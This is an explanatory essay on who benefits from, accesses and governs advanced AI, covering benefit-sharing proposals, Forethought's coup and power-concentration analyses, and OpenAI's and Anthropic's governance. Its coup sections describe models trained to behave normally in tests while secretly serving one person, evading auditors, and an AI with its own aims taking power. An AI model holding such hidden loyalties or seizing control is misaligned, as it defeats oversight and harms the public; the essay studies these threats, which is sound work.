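# Sharing control of advanced AI: who gets access, who decides, and how the decisions could be made collectively

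## Benefits, access and decisions: three things that can be shared

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable general AI systems. "Advanced AI" covers these systems and future ones that match or exceed human experts. A model's developer, the company that trains it and holds the original copy, decides how it behaves, who may use it and at what price, within any limits its government sets. Most plans for sharing advanced AI would share the gains, through taxes on AI profits, cash payments or cheap services. Fewer plans deal with who may use the systems, and fewer still with who gets a vote on how they run.

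In 2023 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, said it wanted the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be shared "widely and fairly". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, though definitions vary; OpenAI defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In the same statement, OpenAI called for independent audits before new releases and public consultation on major decisions. It also listed governance, benefits and access as separate questions for a global conversation, and they are separate, because a person can have any one of them without the other two.

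Benefits are what AI yields, such as money, services or medical discoveries. Access means being able to use a model, on terms that someone else may be able to change or withdraw. A decision right is the recognised power to make, veto or overturn a decision about an AI system. People can have benefits or access without decision rights, just as a pensioner can live on dividends from a power company, or a household can buy its electricity, without having a seat on its board.

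Someone could accept the moral case for sharing the benefits of advanced AI and still leave every decision to the developer. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) starts from this right, adds four other arguments, and concludes that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. It explicitly separates this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have that right too, but they don't defend it in the paper.

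### What people mean by "democratising AI"

Companies have blurred the distinction for years with the phrase "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the phrase. Some speakers mean wider use, as Microsoft did when it promised to bring AI out of "the ivory towers". Others mean wider participation in development, as when the start-up Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers who built a language model covering 46 languages. A third group means spreading the profits. Only the fourth meaning, democratising governance, concerns influence over whether, how and by whom AI is used.

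Seger and colleagues rank governance above the rest, with good reason, because wide availability can do harm. Drug-discovery software is useful mainly to a few pharmaceutical researchers, and someone could use it to find new poisons. If the public could decide, it might license a few laboratories to run the software and then distribute the medicines to everyone. The decision would be more democratic even though fewer people could use the software. Seger and colleagues suggest saying "broad accessibility" when a speaker only means that everyone can have the product.

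One of the paper's examples shows that a company can give people access to a model without sharing decisions about it. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended the company's decision to publish its model for anyone to download by arguing against letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control the most powerful technology in the world. But publishing the model doesn't settle who should make such a major choice, and in this case the company made it.

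*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) takes a harsher view, describing "democratisation" as an economic agenda under which users lease access while the owner keeps control. It argues that large language models, like nuclear power, need so much capital and organisation that nobody can really democratise control of them. The nuclear comparison seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. An operator runs a reactor from one control room, but does so under a licence from a public regulator that can order a shutdown, so central operation does not determine who makes the rules.

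### Why states want the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Countries could share the inputs to AI development (computing power, data, trained staff, know-how), use of the finished systems, or the money the systems earn. One proposal for sharing the money, the Windfall Clause, would have developers promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

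For poorer countries, the attraction is partly growth. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average annual income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. The other attraction is self-determination, since a country that relies on foreign AI for public services has little influence over how that AI develops.

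Leading states have their own reasons to share. They can use shared benefits to win allies and markets, or to reward countries that accept safety rules, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology alongside controls. A country sure of its share might also see less reason to race for the lead. But Dennis and colleagues caution that while sharing money makes losing a race less damaging, sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and follower, and so encourage the follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

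Dennis and colleagues count access as a kind of benefit. That suits a survey of aid, but it obscures the fact that a provider can stop providing access, whereas recipients keep money they have already been paid. The paper devotes much less space to decisions. Just before the conclusion, it suggests "Sharing Governance" as an additional form of benefit sharing and cites a United Nations count of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN. The members of the G7 group of rich democracies belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none.

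### Who can decide what in the life of a model

Following a model from start to finish shows what a decision right could apply to. A developer gathers a very large body of text, images and computer code. A training program runs over this material and adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts the material well. These numbers, called weights, make up the trained model. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further towards the behaviour the developer wants. Fine-tuning uses people's ratings of answers and model rules, which are written principles such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

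Each step involves choices that outsiders could in principle share. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists them: whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, which data to use and how to label them, what design to choose, what to optimise, which values to train in, and what test results justify release. A few people now make most of these decisions. The paper matches these choices to known voting methods. If stakeholders had to agree on the highest tolerable error rate, for example, using the median of their proposals would limit the influence of anyone who named an extreme figure.

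The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Seger and colleagues recount that in early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network, and Meta's approval procedure then had very little effect on who could get them.

Most users of the leading closed models never hold any weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and computers that the developer owns or rents send back an answer. The developer sets the price, chooses which countries and customers to serve and which purposes to allow, and can add standing instructions to every conversation. A government can also intervene, for instance with an export control that requires a licence before technology may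 go to foreign places or persons. The developer can later retrain the model, replace it or switch it off. If a developer publishes open weights, which anyone can download, it cannot do any of this to the copies on other people's machines.

### A country with a share and no vote

Suppose a country of 20 million people signs an agreement with a foreign developer. The developer pays the country $200 million a year out of its revenue. It also offers access to its best model for two million of the country's teachers, pupils and health workers at $4 a month each, a fifth of the $20 list price. This access costs the country $96 million a year, so it comes out $104 million ahead. The deal is generous by the standards of most benefit-sharing proposals, but it gives the country no decision rights.

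First, the developer raises its list price to $50. It has kept every promise it made, including the discount, but the country now pays $10 per user per month, or $240 million a year. The country's gain of $104 million becomes a loss of $40 million.

Next the developer changes the model's rules so that it refers all questions about drug doses to a doctor. That may well prevent accidents in rich cities, but in the country's rural clinics, where nurses work alone, it removes the most useful thing the model did. The developer may be right on balance, but nobody from the clinics took part in the decision, and the country has nowhere to appeal.

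A developer can retire a model version that a health ministry has spent a year testing. Such retirements are routine, and they already affect academic researchers. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those papers, 71.6% used at least one model version that the providers had marked for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that they had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, the providers had shut down every such model, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official service. These figures partly reflect how eagerly the field takes up new models, and a retired model usually has a better successor. But a ministry that has certified one version for clinical use still has to repeat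 the certification for its replacement.

A foreign government could also end the service. For states without a leading developer, access is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Dennis and colleagues foresee that the threat alone may lead a state whose public services run on foreign AI to adopt policies it dislikes to keep those services running.

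The country could have bargained for an access right, meaning access protected by a rule so that neither the developer nor a government can withdraw it at will. A price ceiling, a year's notice of changes and a deposited copy of the weights would have dealt with much of the trouble over price and retirement, provided that they also bound the developer's government. They would not have given the clinics a say in the new model rules, and the revenue share does not either, however large it is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the more general point that redistributing income does not deal with disparities in wealth, and therefore in power.

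The reverse is also possible. A citizens' panel could set a model's rules even if half the panel's members could not afford to use it.

### Reasons to share control

The argument from consent concerns people who never agreed to the development of advanced AI. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) object that a few people at a few companies are choosing, for everyone, to pursue a technology that could transform everyone's life, when citizens in a democracy are supposed to govern together as equals. They accept that guardrails are necessary, but they also want the public to decide whether to build AGI in the first place. Participatory design, a related tradition, began in the 1970s, when trade unions bargained over the computer systems in their workplaces. *Participatory AI* (2025) adopts that tradition's principle that the people affected by a technology should control it.

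Consultation does not meet this demand. Lazar and Pascal write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs has already set the agenda. Bachmann and colleagues give a formal version, in which an AI system is a function *f* that takes a request *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of the people affected, and returns an output *Y*. If *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *f*(*X*) for all stated preferences, the system treats everyone equally by ignoring everyone. One test they suggest is to count how often people who state a preference end up no worse off than if they had kept silent. Their model does not count the developer as a stakeholder, because the developer chooses *f*. Even if a system scored perfectly on such a test, the developer could replace it the next day.

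I find the argument from consent the hardest to answer and the hardest to act on, because the people affected live in every country and many of their governments do not consult them.

Another reason is protection against abuse and recklessness. If a few people can impose their will despite everyone else's resistance, it is worth giving others a veto, even if they are no wiser than those few. Seger and colleagues attribute the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill largely to BP's cost-cutting, and they expect competition to push AI developers to take similar risks.

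Sharing control may also bring in better information. The nurses in the invented country knew something that the developer's staff did not. But a developer can learn a good deal from surveys and complaints without giving up any power. The need for better information is therefore a clear reason to consult people, but a reason to let them vote only where the developer has an incentive to ignore what they say.

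Finally, promises to share AI profits could go unmet, like the long-standing UN target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded that target in 2023. People with a vote on the sharing arrangement could at least defend their share.

### Reasons not to

The most common objection to sharing is misuse, and it applies mainly to access. With more users, there are more people who might build a weapon or attack a network, and Dennis and colleagues warn that nobody can recall a capability once copies are everywhere. Holders of a decision right don't need access to the model, and they might restrict access more tightly than the developer would. But they might also vote to loosen the safeguards, so sharing decisions can still lead to misuse.

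Slowness is a more direct problem. Dennis and colleagues concede that traditional UN processes often move too slowly for AI, and Bachmann and colleagues would require a separate authorisation for every use of a general-purpose system. A developer that finds a dangerous fault cannot wait for an assembly to meet. In an emergency, most constitutions let an executive act at once and answer for it later, which works if someone can actually reverse the decision.

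Collective decisions can also be captured by particular interests. Seger and colleagues observe that open consultations mostly attract people who select themselves, which weakens any claim to speak for the public. They prefer sortition, which draws a representative sample by lot, as in a citizens' assembly. Sortition deals with self-selection, but it does less to limit the influence of investors or of whoever writes the briefing papers. Lazar and Pascal expect that investors who put in tens of billions of dollars will end up setting a company's agenda whatever its legal structure.

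Sharing control can also weaken accountability. When one chief executive releases a harmful model, people know whom to blame, sue or dismiss. If a panel of 500 people approved the release on a committee's advice, the company can blame the panel, which disbanded months ago.

### OpenAI's promises in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI made a firmer promise. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that giving everyone access was not enough and that the company also had to ensure that key decisions were made through democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs". He allowed that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more "resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a German news report, compared the text with the company's 2018 charter and found less about the dangers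 of future AGI and more about power and prosperity now. It added that critics could read OpenAI's stand against concentrated power as a response to political pressure and looming regulation.

Two texts followed in June. A policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) repeated the principles, backed American laws on testing and reporting, and raised international governance bodies as an idea for the future. Its commitment on people's "real agency to shape the AI future they want" was to make the technology "freely and safely accessible", which is again a form of access. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), promised to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also wanted an international organisation through which the world could slow the most advanced development when necessary. That would be a large decision right, but they did not say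 who would sit in the organisation or whether OpenAI would have to obey it.

Anyone who wants to know what a promise like this amounts to can ask five questions.

1. Which decision is at stake? A vote on the wording of model rules gives no say over prices, or over whether to train the next model.
2. Who makes it? "Democratic processes" could mean a parliament, a citizens' assembly or an online survey.
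3. How do these people get their position, and how can anyone remove them? Members whom the developer picks and pays may find it hard to overrule the developer.
4. Who can block the decision? A government, a large investor or a cloud provider may hold a veto that appears in no charter.
5. Who can withdraw the whole arrangement? Altman undertakes to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, which leaves the power to change them with OpenAI.

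## How AI could put power in few hands: the Forethought analyses

Vetoes and appeals matter most when the people they restrain could otherwise do as they pleased. Power is concentrated when a few people can get their way despite everyone else's resistance. The world today is very unequal but still far from the extreme case. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's introduction to the problem for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company for as much as 1%, so even the strongest have to bargain.

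Hadshar works at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that studies how societies could prepare for very capable AI. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

### Why rulers need other people

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone. Soldiers have to enforce a ruler's orders, officials have to turn them into permits and payments, and workers have to keep the power stations running, and all of these people can refuse. In March 1920 a nationalist official named Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers took Berlin with loyal troops. Ministry staff would not carry out their orders, the unions called a general strike, and the new government collapsed within five days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained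 President Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup failed after three days.

A plotter who needs fewer people is more likely to get all of them. If each person goes along with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 20 people is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance of getting all three, if the plot needs only three, is about 73%. Real conspirators watch one another and tend to change sides together, so the true figures would differ, but needing fewer people would still help the plotter.

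Davidson and his co-authors expect that AI able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers could bring the number close to zero. The effect would go beyond coups, because governments make many of their everyday concessions to people whose labour, taxes and willingness to fight they need. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) similarly argues from history that modern democracies arose and survived under unusual conditions, which automation may end.

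AI would also change how an army refuses orders. Human soldiers decide whether to obey separately, or at least unit by unit. Copies of one model have had the same training, so in the same situation they would probably all refuse or all obey. Whoever writes the model's rules would therefore decide in advance what each soldier used to decide when the order came. An army of copies might be a better safeguard than a human army if it reliably refused unlawful orders, but it would be no safeguard if it obeyed only its commander.

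### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would raise the risk. The most visible is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Soldiers in many democracies swear loyalty to a constitution, and the law often obliges them to refuse plainly criminal orders. A head of government or a general could replace them with AI systems that obey whoever is at the top. This could be done openly, because an army that always does what its commander wants can look well run.

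Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. Someone with enough influence inside a developer could train a model to behave normally in tests and everyday use while secretly serving that person. Ministries and armed forces might then buy the model without knowing this. AI systems also help to build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Auditors could miss it because the behaviour may appear only in circumstances they never think to test.

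A few people in a company or a government might also have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research, and build up an advantage before outsiders knew the systems existed.

Using AI to stage a coup would also be risky for the plotter, who would have to trust it with the use of force and would have few people left to monitor it. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, the plotter would already have given it much of what it needed to take power itself.

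### What Forethought would do about it

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies that match the dangers fairly closely. It recommends that developers and governments adopt rules requiring AI systems, including the versions governments use, to refuse to help anyone seize power. Independent auditors should check the systems for hidden loyalties, and developers should secure their training process so that no insider can secretly tamper with it. To prevent exclusive access, developers should share their strongest capabilities with several parties, so that those meant to check a leader have AI as good as the leader's. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

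Buying from several suppliers could create a veto in practice, though it would give no outsider a formal right to make decisions. If three companies' models each ran a third of a country's military systems and one company's models had a hidden loyalty, two-thirds of the force would still be able to resist.

The weakness of these remedies is that developers and governments would have to impose most of them on themselves. They have the most reason to do so early, while nobody knows who will lead, because a group that is clearly ahead gives up much more by agreeing. A chief executive who fears that a rival will take the lead may accept limits on everyone, and a governing party that expects to lose an election some day has a similar reason to accept them.

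### How a lead of three months could grow

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as fairly interchangeable, and puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But she argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same lead in months could mean a far larger lead in capability.

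Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many AI tests into one index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a company three months ahead of its rival leads by about 3.5 points.

Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to do most of the company's research, and the company's progress becomes ten times as fast, or 140 points a year. The rival reaches the same threshold three months later. During those three months the leader gains 35 points, which would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. Once the rival speeds up too, both companies improve at the same rate, so the gap stays at 35 points.

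The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. It also depends on how quickly the rival can copy the leader, through published results, hired staff or stolen weights. The gap for other values is:

| Pace of research after the speed-up | Rival three months behind | Rival one month behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Three times as fast | 10.5 points | 3.5 points |
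| Ten times as fast | 35 points | 11.7 points |

If AI speeds up research threefold and the rival cuts its delay to one month, the gap is no larger than it was at the start. No one knows how many index points it would take to overpower an army, either. The index measures performance on tests, and a company far ahead on tests would still have to build things or persuade people.

Cotra thinks the leading company could nonetheless reach a point where no other AI was good enough to defend against its systems. People already need AI to find and fix software flaws as fast as other AI discovers them, and the police and the military may come to depend on AI in the same way. In the extreme case, she writes, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". A government that bought the company's AI would depend on a system whose loyalties the company had trained. If the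 company kept the AI to itself, it might develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. The executive branch could then control what the models are trained to do and when they are released, which would create its own power concentration problems.

### AI that obeys the law

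Cotra herself proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. She also proposes requiring them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model differently. A third party would have to verify that companies complied.

Under the second proposal, AI workers would resemble accountants who refuse to falsify the books even when the chief executive asks. The company could still choose its products and prices and give its models ordinary instructions, but it could no longer use the models for fraud, illegal surveillance or a coup. This would limit the developer's power without requiring an assembly or a vote on each decision, because legislatures and courts have already made the rules.

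A model told to obey the law still needs guidance on how to act, though, because laws conflict, leave gaps and differ between countries, and a model acting within seconds cannot wait for a court to decide what they mean. If the developer writes that guidance, it regains some of the power that the proposal was supposed to remove.

The proposal also protects people better against a company than against a government. A head of government often has lawful command of the armed forces, can lawfully declare an emergency, and may have a majority that can rewrite the law. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to adopt a new constitution on its own, which it did the following year. Critics accused the party of entrenching itself in power, but a model that simply obeyed the law would have refused few of the government's orders. In a dictatorship, such a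 model might refuse none. Rules against helping anyone seize or entrench power, as in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cover more of these cases, but they require someone to judge when a lawful government has gone too far.

### The estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post in Forethought's newsletter by an author using the name nonplus, gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

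The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at nearly everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. That reliability would make AI a more dependable tool for a dictator. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would halve the figure to 11.5%, then add something for the risk if they don't both hold.

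These numbers are largely the judgement of one person, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and calls the inputs "gut estimates", including the more detailed ones that feed a simple model. The model can make those guesses consistent with one another, but it can't add evidence. The estimates are too rough to distinguish 23% from 15% or 35%, and a sceptic could reasonably start from a much lower number.

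The relative sizes are more useful because nonplus gives a reason for them that people can dispute. According to nonplus, a company acting alone is less dangerous mainly because its own government could notice its growing power and has the means to stop it. In Cotra's scenario, the government may no longer have those means, since its police and army already run on the company's AI. The danger therefore depends largely on whether a government would notice and act before it became dependent on that AI.

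An alliance between a head of government and an AI company would remove the obstacle each faces alone. The head of government has legal authority and an army but may lack the best AI, while the company has the AI but answers to the state. Moving decisions from a company to a government therefore does not necessarily spread power, and it could make such an alliance easier. It would help only if the legislature, the courts or another body could overrule the head of government.

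### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, to the point of existential catastrophe. This doesn't require a single breakthrough or hostile AI. It could result from existing trends and incentives, as companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better.

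Suppose, for example, that a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a general strike halves wage payments. The government loses 30% of its income and has to negotiate. Over the next 20 years, AI takes over most of the work, and the wage share of revenue falls to 6%. The same strike now costs the government only 3% of its income. People can still vote and protest, but they have lost one way of making the government listen, even though no one meant to take it from them.

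The defences against a coup do little here. Auditors would find no hidden loyalty, and a law-following model would have no reason to refuse to help replace a clerk with software, because doing so is legal. Kulveit and colleagues call for research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society, which are much vaguer measures than an audit. They also want ways to strengthen human influence. People who lost their economic leverage could still have influence through a formal vote, as long as those who run the state had to respect the result.

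*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because AI development needs chip factories, electricity, investors and a fairly orderly state, and millions of people who are losing their income and influence might disrupt any of these while they still can. Unrest could stop people from losing more power, or it could give a leader an excuse to rely on AI police.

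Hadshar describes an outcome between a coup and this leaderless drift. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, she argued that an elite with very powerful AI could come to dominate without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Elections would continue, but they might no longer matter much.

### Would institutions slow it down?

The most direct challenge to the fast scenarios comes from researchers who expect AI to change society only as fast as organisations can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, technologies they consider transformative but still "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still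 think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change.

In one of their examples, AI may design drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. A government that wanted to replace its soldiers with machines would face similar bottlenecks. It would have to pay for the machines, build and test them, and train people to maintain them. In a democracy, it would also need a budget from the legislature every year. All of this gives opponents time to notice.

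Kapoor and colleagues also have doubts about AI automating AI research, which the growing lead depends on. They take the prospect seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. When they had frontier systems attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This finding applies only to the systems they tested, and a few years of fast progress could reverse it. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. AI could also speed up research without doing all of it, since much of the work is code and experiments whose results are easy to check.

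In reply to those who rely on institutions, Hadshar argues that checks and balances "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds". Vast numbers of fast AI workers might get around them. For example, if a court takes eight months to hear a case, a plan that takes eight weeks could be finished before the court rules on it.

Both sides have a point, and which one is closer to the truth probably depends on who is trying to gain power. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it changes how it works, but a ruler who controls the regulators and the budget can bring AI into the security services much faster. Bottlenecks are therefore weakest in autocracies and in the parts of a democracy where one person gives the orders, which is also where nonplus places most of the risk. They offer even less protection against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades.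 Kapoor and colleagues also argue that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

### Competition as a safeguard, and its cost

If several companies' AI stayed roughly equally capable, none of them could overpower the rest. This balance is less likely to last if AI is a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two, usually because the fixed costs are huge, as with a city's water pipes. Training a leading model also has a huge fixed cost, but the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in 2025 that AI is not a natural monopoly. At least three companies now sell similar models, which supports their argument. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

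The companies' suppliers are much more concentrated. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If a dozen model developers all rented their computing capacity from those three firms, they would be less independent of one another than they looked.

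Goldstein and Salib's claim also does little to weaken the argument about growing leads. One company could pull ahead by using its AI to improve its AI, even in an industry where costs alone would allow ten companies to compete. A healthy market also offers little protection against a head of government seizing power, since that person already has an army.

Keeping competitors level also makes the race less safe. A company three months ahead of its rival can test a model for almost three months and still release it first, but a company one week ahead has only a week. Cotra accepts that a tighter race leaves less room for work on alignment and control, and adds that keeping companies exactly level would be hard anyway. Dennis and colleagues made a similar point about states, which may join a race once shared technology gives them a chance of catching the leader. A large lead gives the leader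 time to be careful, but nobody can make the leader use that time well, and the lead could also let it overpower everyone else.

One way to ease the conflict is to share the power to inspect models and block their release, without giving every rival the same capabilities. Auditors could test a leading model for hidden loyalties, and a regulator could block its release, without either being able to build a competing model. If every company had to test for a minimum period, careful companies would no longer lose ground to careless ones. Governments could also develop the strongest systems together, which would make development less of a race. But a testing rule that bound only the democracies would slow them relative to an autocracy that ignored it, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the two largest routes in the November estimates.

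## Who controls the developer: OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

A company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them for neglecting their duties, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained in 2023, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders' financial interests first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement, arguing that investors alone should not control a technology that could harm or help everyone. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation picks the board. At Anthropic, a handful of trustees picks most of it, and since the company went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held a majority of the votes on nearly all other matters.

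### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Both businesses are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, introduced in 2013. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to go public, describes its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

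The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Suppose tests leave some doubt about a new model, and three more months of testing would cost $2 billion in sales. The board may legally wait, and may say openly that it is doing so for the public's sake. It may also legally release the model the next day, provided that the directors have informed themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a conclusion that a person of sound judgment could reach.

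If the board balances competing interests badly, those harmed, such as a hospital that relies on Claude, can't sue over the balancing unless they own enough stock. Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders, who in a listed company must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and at that price $2 million buys about 24,100 of them. A pension fund could easily qualify, but it would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to weigh the public interest at all or had done so absurdly.

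Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to consider the public but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each given another body power over their boards.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the charity's board kept control of it. Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a vote on the board. The charity had no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote a director out, and the directors chose their own successors.

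On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to anyone who followed them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were gone.

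The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its powers and had fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, but his conduct had not required dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that year that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

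The board used its undisputed right to remove the chief executive, but the decision lasted less than a week. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote, but the staff could leave together and Microsoft had the money and computers to put them back to work, which gave them almost the same power as a veto. A better prepared board might have held out. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, and Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. Even so, any board with the power to dismiss a popular founder now has to consider how much of the company would remain if it did.

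### The restructuring and the two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. But a charity can't freely give up its assets, because state attorneys general supervise what happens to them. OpenAI had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talks with both offices, it announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

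OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. By OpenAI's own figures, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, worth around $130 billion, and a warrant that would bring it more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. These percentages determine who gets the money, but a separate right lets the Foundation appoint every director and remove any of them at any time, so an investor who bought all the other shares still could not appoint one.

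The attorneys general set conditions before they agreed not to object. Under them, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty. In the example of the doubtful model, OpenAI's directors could not count the $2 billion. But the rule would be hard to enforce against a board that wanted to hurry, since the board could judge the danger to be small and never mention the money.

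The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can order changes to a model or halt its release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings, but is not a director of the company. When the restructuring took effect, everyone else on the Foundation's board, including Altman, was also on the company's board. The Foundation could dismiss the company's directors at any time, but most of its members would have been dismissing themselves. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not also on the company's board.

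The Foundation's support alone would not be enough to sell the company. Delaware law normally requires both the board and a majority of the voting shares to approve a merger or a change to the charter. The Foundation can block either one because it chooses the directors, but it holds only about a quarter of the stock, so it may need investors' votes to get one approved. In February 2025, OpenAI's old board unanimously rejected a $97.4 billion offer for the charity's assets from a group led by Elon Musk. OpenAI's users had no part in that decision and would have no part in deciding on a future bid.

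Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that might value it at up to $1 trillion. A listing would require the company to disclose more, but it would not in itself transfer the Foundation's right to appoint the board.

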